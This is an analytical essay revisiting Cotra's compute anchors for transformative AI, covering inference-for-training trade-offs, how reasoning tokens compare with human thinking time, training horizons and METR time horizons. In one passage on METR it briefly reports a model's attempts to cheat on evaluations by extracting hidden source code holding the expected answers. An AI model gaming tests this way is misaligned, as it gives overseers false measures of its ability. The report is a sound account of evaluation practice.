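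The researchers also used earlier data from two cybersecurity tests. On a set of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. The other test simulates a 32-step attack and allows up to 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model, and Mythos Preview, the newest, both levelled off before using that many. The older model had probably reached the limit of its ability, while the newer one had already completed most of the steps. Only the older model's plateau looks like the vertical part of an equal-capability curve, where only more training helps.

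The testing procedure can also produce a plateau. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, at least 92% of unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, long before it ran out of tokens. Splitting the same total budget across ten separate runs, and counting a question as solved if any run was correct, raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. A plateau in one long run is therefore weak evidence that more inference compute would not help.

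Most of these gains also depend on knowing which answer is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the models were told whether each submission was correct and 8.3 when they were not. Even the 8.3-point gain comes from scoring each model on its best submission. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most tests.

McFadyen and colleagues did not compare the models' training compute, so their results don't show how much training compute a given amount of inference compute can replace. The results do suggest that better-trained models can make use of more inference. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than the newer ones. Across the tests, newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently. Using fewer tokens was a less reliable source of improvement.

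Longer reasoning can even make a model less accurate. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to elicit this effect. In one, the model has to count two items, such as an apple and an orange, in a text that also contains irrelevant mathematics. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to reason for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions, but only when the researchers compared its shorter and longer answers to the same questions. This comparison is weaker evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, because R1 may write more when its reasoning has already gone wrong.

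The effect of longer reasoning depends on the model and the task. OpenAI's o3 improved with longer reasoning when the distractions were code, and models kept their high accuracy on standard arithmetic tests. In a prediction task, longer reasoning led models to rely on irrelevant details, but a few worked examples largely fixed the problem. Gema and colleagues therefore show that more inference compute sometimes hurts performance, but this need not change the equal-capability curve, because a user who knows that a task does not need long reasoning can choose a lower setting.

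### Converting an anchor of 1e31 FLOP

The median of Cotra's short-horizon anchor is 1e31 FLOP of training compute, for a model that runs at about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. The table starts from that training run and shows how many times more inference compute per task a model with a smaller training run would need. The rate of 0.7 comes from the corrected GPQA result, 1.2 from Hex, and 2 from repeated attempts when checking an answer takes little compute.

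| Training run | Rate of 0.7 | Rate of 1.2 | Rate of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e31 FLOP | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1e30 FLOP | 5 | 16 | 100 |
| 1e29 FLOP | 25 | 250 | 10,000 |
| 1e28 FLOP | 130 | 4,000 | 1,000,000 |

Inference compute can replace only a limited amount of training compute, even though the arithmetic could continue indefinitely. For tasks whose answers are hard to check, Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates support a saving of about one order of magnitude, which lowers the training requirement to 1e30 FLOP. Combining techniques might lower it to 1e29. The last row applies only to tasks whose answers are easy to check, at the rate of 2. None of these estimates supports reducing training compute below 1e28 FLOP, however much inference compute is added.

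The last row also takes a great deal of computation to use. A task that takes the original model an hour of subjective time uses 3.6e19 FLOP. With a million times more inference it would use 3.6e25 FLOP, so fewer than 300 such tasks would take as much computation as the 1e28 FLOP training run. The amount needed would shrink over time, since Epoch AI points out that the cost of reaching a given level of ability through inference falls quickly.

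If Cotra's 2020 trends in algorithms, hardware prices and spending all continue, an order of magnitude of training compute corresponds to about two and a half years of progress. Replacing one order of magnitude with inference compute would therefore bring the forecast date forward by about two and a half years, and replacing three would bring it forward by seven or eight. Either correction is larger than the 0.3 orders of magnitude from counting a reinforcement learning stage that uses as much compute as pretraining.

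The smaller saving is the safer assumption for a transformative model, because much of the work in the economy can't be checked both easily and reliably. Even a saving of one order of magnitude is an extrapolation, because the runs behind the GPQA estimate used at most 1e27 FLOP of training compute, 10,000 times less than the anchor.

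## How many seconds of human thought is a chain of thought worth?

Most of the anchors compare a model with a person by the computation each performs per subjective second, which for a model is the time it takes to process as much data as a person would in one second. This unit is easy to apply to a model that only reads, because the length of the text determines how many seconds to count. But a reasoning model may read a question of 100 tokens and then write 10,000 tokens before it answers. To compare the model with a brain, a forecaster has to decide how many of those tokens make up a second.

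### From 17 minutes to 28 hours

Cotra expected a transformative model to need between 0.1 and 10 forward passes per second. In a forward pass, the network runs once on its input, and a language model reads or writes one token. She based this range on several human speeds. Each synapse fires about 0.1 to 2 times a second, so if parameters are like synapses, a model should use each parameter about that often. People speak about 2.5 words a second, read about 4 and type slightly more than one. An ordinary reaction takes about 250 milliseconds and a fighter pilot's closer to 100, so a model that must react as fast as people would need 4 to 10 passes a second.

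The table uses each speed to convert a 10,000-token chain of thought into human time, counting one token per word.

| Human speed | Tokens per subjective second | Length of a 10,000-token chain |
|---|---|---|
| Very fast reactions | 10 | 17 minutes |
| Reading, or ordinary reactions | 4 | 42 minutes |
| Speaking | 2.5 | 67 minutes |
| Synapses, highest rate | 2 | 83 minutes |
| Typing | 1 | 2.8 hours |
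| Synapses, lowest rate | 0.1 | 28 hours |

English text has roughly four tokens for every three words. Correcting for this would shorten the reading, speaking and typing times by a quarter, which is small compared with the hundredfold difference between the top and bottom rows.

These are speeds at which people take in information or act on it, not speeds of thought. Cotra used them to estimate how fast a model would have to run to do a person's job, not how much thinking a token contains. She also notes that researchers can often choose the number of passes per second. For very long tasks, she expected researchers to need thousands per second because training would otherwise take too long. Running a model faster gets it through a chain of thought sooner but doesn't change how many subjective seconds the chain lasts.

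### Current models on the brain's scale

A model with 1e11 (100 billion) active parameters performs about 2e11 FLOP per token. At a reading speed of four tokens a second, this comes to 8e11 FLOP per subjective second, or roughly 1e12. Cotra's central value for a transformative model is 1e16, four orders of magnitude higher. The gap is 5.7 orders of magnitude at the slowest token rate in her range and 3.7 at the fastest.

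Some models whose sizes are public fall even further below 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. At reading speed, DeepSeek-R1, with 37 billion active parameters, uses 3e11, and the larger of OpenAI's gpt-oss models uses 4e10. Even if the larger of DeepSeek's V4 models used all its 1.6 trillion parameters for every token, it would use only 1.3e13. These figures leave out attention.

Most of the gap comes from the number of parameters. Cotra expected a transformative model to have about 3e14, 3,000 times as many as the illustrative model. The remaining factor of about four comes from how often the model uses each parameter. She assumed about 30 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, while a language model at reading speed performs eight.

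On this scale, R1 has only three times the computing power of the network that Cotra placed between a bee's brain and a mouse's, yet it solves about 80% of AIME problems. This may be partly because written mathematics needs much less computation than everything else a brain does, such as seeing and moving a body. The comparison may also understate R1's reasoning, because a 10,000-token chain lasts 42 minutes at reading speed, whereas AIME contestants have an average of 12 minutes per problem (three hours for 15 problems).

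### More seconds, or more computation in each?

Suppose the model with 1e11 active parameters writes 10,000 tokens on an AIME problem, which takes 2e15 FLOP. If the tokens it writes count as experience, just like the tokens it reads, the model spends 42 subjective minutes on the problem, at 8e11 FLOP per subjective second. Reasoning for longer adds subjective seconds but doesn't change the FLOP per subjective second.

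But a chain of thought is the model's own work, not data from outside. Contestants also do a lot of mental work between reading a problem and writing down the answer, and an estimate of the brain's computation includes all of it within their 12 minutes. If we count the chain the same way, its 2e15 FLOP are spread over 12 minutes, which gives 2.8e12 FLOP per subjective second. Reasoning for longer then raises the FLOP per subjective second.

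| What the model writes | Total FLOP | Tokens counted as experience | Tokens counted as internal work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of 10,000 tokens | 2e15 | 42 minutes at 8e11 FLOP per second | 12 minutes at 2.8e12 |
| One chain of 100,000 tokens | 2e16 | 6.9 hours at 8e11 | 12 minutes at 2.8e13 |
| Ten parallel chains of 10,000 tokens | 2e16 | Ten thinkers, 42 minutes each, at 8e11 each | 12 minutes at 2.8e13 |

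Cotra's wording favours counting tokens as experience, because she treats a token the model generates like one it reads. But she wanted to match the computation a brain uses for the same work, and counting the chain as internal work fits that purpose better. The choice mattered little in 2020, when language models mostly answered immediately.

Parallel attempts are harder to classify. The brain estimate adds up some 1e14 to 1e15 synapses that all work at once and constantly pass signals to one another. Adding up the FLOP per second of parallel chains therefore makes more sense when the chains exchange results as they work. Independent attempts share nothing until a vote or a checker picks the answer, so ten of them are more like ten people in separate rooms than like one person with a larger brain.

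Even when the chain counts as internal work, the illustrative model falls far short of 1e16. To reach it, the model would have to write 50,000 tokens for every second a person needs, or 36 million tokens for one AIME problem, which is more than the 30 million that McFadyen and colleagues allowed for a whole software-engineering task.

How tokens are converted to subjective seconds doesn't change the total computation of a training run that has already happened. Cotra's formula multiplies FLOP per subjective second by the number of subjective seconds per data point, and the product is the same either way. The conversion does change a forecast, because Cotra starts from the brain's computation and derives the number of parameters from it. If tokens count as experience, only an enormous network can reach 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. If they count as internal work, a network with 1e11 parameters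 could reach it by generating more tokens per subjective second, and by her scaling rule it would need about 600 times fewer data points than a network with 3e14 parameters. With the same horizon in subjective seconds, the median of the short-horizon anchor would fall from 1e31 to about 2e28 FLOP.

That fall is best read as a limit, because it assumes that long reasoning is as useful as a larger network. The evidence on replacing training with inference supports a saving of nearly three orders of magnitude only for tasks whose answers are easy to check.

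*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026), from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, draws a similar distinction. If a task takes a person ten times as long and an AI uses ten times as many tokens on it, the AI's computation per hour of human work stays the same, whereas using more tokens on a task of the same length raises it. Redwood Research suspects that new models in 2025 progressed mostly by completing longer tasks without much more computation relative to the human cost. The gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad was a likely exception, since some of it came from productively using far more computation per problem. If this is right, most of the year's growth in inference compute per task added subjective seconds and did little to close the gap with 1e16.

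### What human response times can show

The best-known direct comparison of reasoning length with human thinking time is de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. They gave people and reasoning models the same problems, which were of seven types, including arithmetic, intuitive reasoning and puzzles with coloured grids. According to MIT, where the team works, they timed people to the millisecond but counted tokens for the models, because a model's running time depends mostly on its hardware.

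The models used more tokens on the problems that took people longer. For DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between tokens and response times averaged 0.57 within problem types and was 0.97 across the seven types. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and the grid puzzles took the most of both.

A correlation of 0.97 may seem to promise a conversion rate, but it cannot provide one. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, which follows up this work, correlate the logarithms of the two quantities. This tests how closely the problems follow a line of the form

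**log C = a + b log T**

Here C is the number of tokens the model writes and T is the time people take. The correlation measures how close the points are to the line, whatever the values of a and b, but the conversion rate, C/T, depends on both. The rate is the same for every problem only if b is exactly 1. If b were 0.5, a problem that took people 100 times as long would take the model only ten times as many tokens, so each token would correspond to ten times as many seconds on the harder problem. This could happen even with a perfect correlation. Hu and Wang plot tokens and human times on separately scaled axes, so the close match between the curves in their charts doesn't show the rate either.

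The researchers tested whether the match between token counts and human response times depends on how much effort the model is told to make. They ran the two gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort on six of the seven types of problem, leaving out the grid puzzles because these seem to depend on visual skills. They compared the token counts with response times from 24 to 310 people per type. The correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 within types, and the correlation across types was about 0.89 at every level of effort.

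This stability is weaker evidence than it sounds. Doubling every token count would double the number of tokens per human second but leave the correlation of the logarithms unchanged. In fact, the effort setting hardly changed the counts, and on arithmetic the models wrote about as much at high effort as at low. Hu and Wang write in their methods that an unchanged correlation would be uninformative if the setting failed to change the length of the reasoning. They still interpret the result as showing that the models learn during training how to divide effort among problems and treat the setting only as an upper limit. Their statistical tests were inconclusive, though the results leaned towards no effect.

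A more basic dispute is whether the model needs the tokens to reach its answer. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied how much the larger gpt-oss model reasoned on six of the tasks, including a condition with no reasoning at all. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six. The model also wrote about as many tokens for one-digit sums as for two-digit sums, although people took longer over two-digit sums. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models have simply learned to write more on harder problems because those problems come with longer solutions in the training data. If a model answers equally well without its chain of thought, the chain has replaced little or no human thinking on that problem, however long it is.

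Hu and Wang answer with a larger set of arithmetic comparisons, such as sums with and without carrying. The models wrote more tokens for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying slowed people down on sums written in digits but not clearly on sums written in words, and the larger model showed the same pattern. This makes it less likely that the models follow a crude rule about length. But some of the 47 differences are too small to be statistically reliable, so the count is much stronger evidence that people and models order problems similarly by difficulty than that they share a scale of difficulty.

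Studies of other tasks suggest that even the ordering is far from universal:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Finding the best explanation for a set of facts, in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) | Tokens still correlated with human time after an adjustment for the length of each question |
| Judging pairs of offensive posts, in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) | A correlation of only 0.15 to 0.19 over all decisions, but much higher after averaging by type of decision |
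| Judging invented words, in *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) | No general relation, though OpenAI's o4-mini tended to write more on items that people found harder |

The adjustment for question length matters because human response times include time spent reading, while the token counts cover only what the model writes. In the experiment on finding explanations, question length alone correlated with response time at 0.67. Hu and Wang did not adjust for question length, so reading time may account for some of the agreement they found. In the study of offensive posts, the correlation between averages was nearly as high as the variation in people's own times would allow. Reasoning length is thus a fair guide to which kinds of decision people find hard, but it does not reliably predict how long a particular decision will take them.

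### Why the rate won't stay fixed

A person who needs ten minutes for each of two unrelated problems needs about 20 minutes for both. Reasoning tokens do not reliably add up this way, according to The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*. It describes a test in which researchers joined pairs of competition mathematics problems into 250 composite questions. Most of the ten models thought for longer when a single problem was harder, but none had an effort on the composite questions that matched the sum of its efforts on the separate problems. A rate for converting tokens to seconds that is measured on single problems will therefore be wrong for longer work made up of several problems.

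The rate also depends on whether the model succeeds. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem. People spent less time when they got the problem wrong, while models spent more tokens. If time and tokens measured the same kind of effort, they should have changed in the same direction, all else being equal. Converting the tokens in a failed chain of thought into seconds can therefore suggest a lot of human thinking on a problem that a person would have abandoned early.

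Training changes the rate as well. OpenAI's o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. At reading speed, 10,000 tokens from o1 would count as 42 minutes, and the 3,300 tokens o3 needs for the same result would count as 14. Distillation can even make the length of a chain of thought a worse guide to which problems take people longer. Hu and Wang cite an earlier experiment in which models fine-tuned on a teacher's reasoning still wrote long chains of thought, but the average correlation between chain length and human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the teachers.

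Tokens are hard to convert into seconds of human thought partly because they differ so much in content. One token may complete the decisive step of a proof and the next may be a filler word, but a token count gives them equal weight. Some of the computation may also never appear in the text. De Varda told MIT that chains of thought often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right, and that the real computation probably happens in an abstract form inside the network. Counting FLOP instead of tokens includes this hidden computation, since every token takes a full pass through the network. But it doesn't measure how much of the computation was useful, or how long a person would have needed for the same result.

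### Ten times the tokens or ten times the time

A conversion rate between tokens and seconds of human thought that works for short tasks might fail for long ones, because people and models may benefit differently from extra thinking. In 2026 Ord asked whether an AI gains as much from ten times the tokens as a person does from ten times the time.

Some evidence comes from a chart by METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. It plots the length of task an agent can complete, in human working time, against the money spent on running it. As Ord describes it, people's results follow a nearly straight line, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task. The agents' lines flatten, because each agent gains less and less from further spending and eventually stops improving. Beyond that point, extra tokens still add to the count of subjective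 seconds, but they don't help the agent do the further work a person would have done in that time.

The comparison is biased toward people, though. METR measures the length of a task by how long people take to do it, so the human line is almost straight by construction, as Ord acknowledges. It also uses the best human performance on each task. A person who can't solve a problem in an hour may not solve it in ten either, so that person's line could flatten too. A fairer test would give the same people several time limits on the same tasks and compare their gains with those of a single model.

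The chart comes from METR's work on GPT-5, released in 2025, and some newer models make better use of long budgets. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) describes two kinds of model. Some benefit from more computation only up to the most they used on any training task, while others keep improving beyond that point. People routinely make good use of more time than they have had on any earlier task, as when a student who has only sat three-hour exams spends a year on a thesis. Tillman thinks this ability is recent in AI and expects it to improve as developers find better ways to manage a model's working text and coordinate several agents.

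A fixed rate between tokens and seconds of human thought could hold until the model reaches its limit on working text. Ord notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can hold a million tokens at once. At reading speed, this is 69 hours of thought, or nearly nine eight-hour working days. Beyond that, the model has to replace its earlier work with a summary, and Ord guesses that each further token would then bring a slightly smaller gain. Ten agents writing 900,000 tokens each would stay under the limit, but they could read only summaries of one another's work. If a single chain of thought ran to many millions of tokens, though, the model would have to summarise its work repeatedly, and Ord thinks a group of agents might then become competitive with it.

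## Does training on reasoning need the long horizons the framework allowed for?

Cotra's short-horizon anchor has a median of 1e31 FLOP and her long-horizon anchor 1e38. They differ only in H, the effective horizon length (how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model helped), which was her largest source of uncertainty. Reasoning models provide evidence about H because developers train them on problems much longer than predicting the next word of a text.

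### Why one data point might last a year

Cotra's case for long horizons starts from how much more practice machines need than people. Developers train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent, which makes a small correction to the parameters after each batch of data. Professional StarCraft players train for a few years, while the AI system AlphaStar played the game for 400,000 subjective years. OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, trained for 7,000 subjective years.

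A transformative model could not practise every job for that long. To make growth ten times faster, it would have to replace workers across much of the economy or greatly speed up research, and either task would involve situations its training data did not fully cover. Cotra concluded that the model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Gradient descent had not become dramatically more efficient in decades of use, and she doubted that researchers could design by hand a replacement that learned as efficiently as people do. She expected them to use gradient descent to find a model that learns quickly through its own internal process, which is known as meta-learning.

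Selecting for fast learning may take a lot of experience. To find out which of two slightly different models learns a trade faster, developers have to let both learn it. Animals that learn well evolved over generations lasting months or years, so Cotra took that length as her default horizon. In such a training run, many copies of a model might compete and cooperate in simulated worlds for subjective years, or a model might spend subjective years on a theorem or a novel before a person judged the result.

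This argument assumes that training has to select for fast learning directly. GPT-3 could already learn some tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although it was trained only to predict the next token. Cotra gave this evidence little weight because people could do most of those tasks in under a minute from a description alone.

### Short steps in long chains

Cotra also gave reasons why the horizon might be much shorter. People can reward behaviour immediately if they know it will help later, as parents do when they reward children for doing homework. Skills from short problems may carry over to long ones, as the rules of addition do from small numbers to large ones. Long-term behaviour may also be simple enough to learn from a few examples. A game of Dota 2 takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI Five learned to beat people with a horizon of about two minutes, because its skill in fast combat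 made up for mediocre strategy.

One of her suggestions closely resembles how reasoning models work. Someone who decides to sell a company can usually explain the decision as a series of short arguments about the offer, the company's value and its prospects. Developers could train a model to make arguments of that length, combine many of them in a chain or a search tree, and then train the model to imitate the result. A decision that seemed to need long-horizon training would then need only short-horizon training.

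Cotra cited expert iteration and iterated distillation and amplification as examples. In expert iteration, a network suggests moves in a game, and a search explores where they lead to find a better move than the network's first choice. Training the network to imitate the search improves it, which makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. AlphaZero, the method Jones used for Hex, is a form of expert iteration. Iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, replaces the search with many copies of a model that each work on part of a question. The next model learns to imitate their combined answer.

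Reasoning models also solve long problems by combining short steps, most of which they learned in pretraining. The table compares the rest of the process with expert iteration.

| | Expert iteration | Reinforcement learning on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| How steps combine | By a search procedure that researchers wrote | However the model chooses as it writes |
| Training signal | A better choice at every step, from the search | One reward for the whole rollout |
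| What training reinforces | The result of the slow process | The slow process itself |
| Using the trained model | Even a quick answer benefits from earlier searches | The best answers still take a long chain |

The horizon depends most on the training signal. Expert iteration shortens the horizon because it gives the network a target to imitate after every move. With GRPO, all the tokens in a rollout share one reward, so training gets no feedback until the rollout ends. The horizon is therefore as long as the chain of thought, which is shorter than Cotra feared but longer than the single reasoning step she hoped for.

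In return, the model learns how to organise its reasoning. R1-Zero began to check its work and try alternatives, although DeepSeek's researchers gave it no examples of this. These habits help over the course of a whole solution, so they are long-horizon skills on a small scale.

Some newer recipes are closer to expert iteration. DeepSeek uses on-policy distillation for its V4 models, so the student learns from the experts at every token, although the experts first had to learn from sparse rewards. Cursor inserts a hint where a rollout went wrong, which also gives the model feedback at that point. Ord described a loop in which a model reasons at length to produce answers that its successor learns to give quickly. This is almost exactly what Cotra proposed.

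Reinforcement learning on reasoning has mostly relied on answers that a computer can check. Christiano's proposal was meant for questions without such answers, such as whether to sell a company. Reasoning models are therefore good evidence that composing short steps works in mathematics and programming, but weaker evidence that it works for the decisions Cotra used to illustrate the idea. Still, progress came early by Cotra's standards, since she thought tactics like these were more likely to bring horizons down to a few subjective minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

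### One bit from 10,000 tokens

Ord argues that reinforcement learning on long tasks gives a model very little to learn from. He estimates the amount in bits in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

In pretraining, each token shows the model what came next in a real text. With about 100,000 possible tokens, this could provide some 16 bits of information, but a model well into pretraining can already predict much of the text, so each token provides only about 3 bits. On a pass-or-fail task, a whole rollout provides at most one bit, and less if the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

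If a rollout has 10,000 tokens, reinforcement learning provides at least 30,000 times less information per token than late pretraining. Ord guesses that agents working on long software tasks use a million tokens per rollout, which raises the factor to 3 million. Reinforcement learning also takes a third more FLOP per token if developers train on every rollout (8P against 6P), so the factors per FLOP are about 40,000 and 4 million. Ord gives a rounded range of 1,000 to 1 million for the reduction in information.

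Sparse rewards also lengthen the horizon. At reading speed, a 10,000-token rollout lasts 42 subjective minutes, well inside Cotra's medium band, which starts at 17 minutes. A single reward is also of little use until training compares it with others. R1-Zero's training compared 16 rollouts per problem, which at this length would last 11 hours in total, close to the medium band's median of 8.8 hours. If all of a model's training worked like this, the medium-horizon anchor of 3e34 FLOP would fit better than the short-horizon anchor.

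But bits are a poor measure of how much a model improves. Each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts had one reward for the answer and one for the format, so together they provided at most about 10 million bits, or 1.3 megabytes. Ord estimates that pretraining provides 3 bits per token, which comes to about 5.5 terabytes for the base model, or 4 million times as much. Yet the model's accuracy on AIME rose fivefold over those rollouts.

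Ord accepts that his figures are only upper limits on what a model can learn, and that some information is more useful than other information. A model nearly always benefits from learning whether a solution worked, but rarely from learning the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. Developers can also give partial credit, which provides more than one bit of information, though Ord doubts a model could use more than a few bits.

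Pretraining is much of the reason reinforcement learning can achieve so much with so few bits. A model that wrote tokens at random would never solve a competition problem, so every reward would be zero and it would learn nothing. Pretraining makes the model succeed often enough for rewards to be informative. In the earlier example of a 100-step solution, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time receives an average of 0.0004 bits per rollout. At 99% per step, it receives about 0.95 bits, roughly 2,000 times as much. Reinforcement learning then only has to select among solutions that the model can already produce.

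This means the long-horizon stage takes less compute than Cotra's formula suggests, because the formula applies a single horizon length, H, to all the data points a model of a given size needs. If pretraining has already taught most of the skills, the model may need far fewer long data points. But pretraining cannot help as much with things its text hardly contains, such as the experience of learning a profession over several years.

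Ord suspects that sparse rewards will make models' abilities narrower. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose, while reinforcement learning improves the tasks developers select. He therefore expects fewer surprising new abilities outside those tasks than appeared with GPT-3 and GPT-4. Tan and colleagues found that training on mathematics barely improved programming or science, which fits this view, but they trained their models on one subject, and leading developers now use many.

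### Averaging over timescales

A transformative model would learn some skills from short data points and others from long ones, so H has to be an average. Cotra considered three possibilities. In one, short-horizon pretraining might teach nearly everything, with a little fine-tuning at the end. In another, a fixed share of the data, perhaps 1% or 10%, might have to be long episodes. If 1% of the data points each lasted a subjective year, the average would be at least 3.7 days, however short the rest were.

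The remaining possibility is that skills transfer partially from each timescale to the next, so that the model needs fewer data points as they get longer. A share q of the data has the shortest horizon, a share q of what remains has the next shortest, and so on. Cotra's results follow if the horizons are powers of ten from one second to a billion seconds, with all the leftover data at the longest:

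**H = Σ q(1 − q)^i × 10^i + (1 − q)^9 × 10^9, with i from 0 to 8**

| q | Share of data points lasting a billion seconds (32 years) | Average horizon | Part of the average that comes from those data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 in 7 | 4.4 years | 97% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 512 | 25 days | 89% |
| 0.8 | 1 in 2 million | 15 minutes | 56% |
| 0.9 | 1 in a billion | 9 seconds | 11% |

Cotra's average for q = 0.8 is 150,000 times shorter than her average for q = 0.2, which lowers the training requirement by 5.2 orders of magnitude. That is about 13 years of progress on her 2020 trends.

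The average is so sensitive because each step up the scale makes data points ten times longer but only 1 − q times as common. Their contribution to the average therefore grows by a factor of 10(1 − q) per step, which is 8 when q is 0.2 and 2 when q is 0.8. When q is 0.9, every timescale below the longest contributes equally. When q is lower, a few extremely long data points can determine the result. If q is 0.8 but no data point has to last longer than a million seconds (about 12 days), the average drops from 15 minutes to 2 minutes.

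Current training has a very short average horizon. The earlier hypothetical model was pretrained on 20 trillion tokens, each counted as a data point lasting a quarter of a subjective second. Suppose its developers then use as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, with 1.2 billion rollouts of 20,000 tokens. Each rollout lasts 5,000 subjective seconds, but rollouts make up only 0.006% of the data points, so the average horizon is about 0.55 seconds. With ten times as many rollouts, it is only about 3 seconds.

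Pretraining supplies so many short data points that a developer can include billions of long attempts without making the average horizon long. But this average describes the data developers use, while Cotra's H describes what a transformative model would need, so an average of half a second does not show that a transformative model could be trained with a horizon that short.

### METR's time horizon

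The "time horizon" in METR's well-known chart is different from the framework's horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. METR tests the agent on more than a hundred software tasks, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

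METR's measure describes what a trained model can do, whereas effective horizon length describes how much experience it takes to train one. A model trained only on next-token prediction might complete an hour-long task if its short-horizon skills carry over. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a long time horizon does not mean that an agent works for that long. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks, because many people could solve them in parallel.

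The two horizons may still be related. In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses Cotra's concept to explain why agents have struggled with long tasks. Developers mostly train on short tasks because these are easy to grade and repeat, whereas a model can't practise founding a company a billion times. The group also suggests that growth in time horizons could accelerate as models acquire the planning and memory skills people use to divide a project into parts. If that is right, a model could learn to handle very long projects without training on examples that long.

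METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* puts the newer rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending.

In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains why this soon looked too low. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for the Opus 4.6 estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test had few very long tasks.

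In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR (2026) later found that the result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat on the tests, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

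Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor can also add different amounts of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty hardly increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. For an AI, going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

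METR expanded the test in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks that required judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving at designing evaluations, though. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

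Results from ordinary work also lag behind the chart. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons in OpenAI's and Google's internal work with horizons on METR's scale predicted from a general index of AI ability. At an 80% success rate, the predictions were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Because the predictions are extrapolations rather than METR's measurements, the gaps are stronger evidence that extending the trend is risky than that the chart is wrong. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and expects horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude.

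This pattern is evidence that short horizons are enough for work that a computer can check. Cotra's case for long horizons remains stronger for work whose success is slow to confirm, such as choosing a research direction. But poor results on judgment tasks do not prove that long training episodes are necessary, because these tasks are also hard to grade and developers may have trained on them less.

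### Learning an unfamiliar game

Cotra's video-game example comes closer to testing whether a model can learn new skills efficiently. She estimated 2e25 FLOP for a model that learns an unfamiliar game as quickly as a person.

She also used the example to argue against her genome anchor. If the number of data points depended only on the size of a mouse's genome, the same training would take about 3e23 FLOP and cost less than $3 million. Researchers had tried meta-learning without coming close to this result, which suggested to her that the genome anchor's estimate was too low.

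ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a similar test of learning. Its turn-based games come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, reports that people could solve all the games, while the leading models scored below 1%. In November, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported much higher scores in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

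| Date | Model | Test setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Leading models | Launch evaluation | Under 1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 79% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
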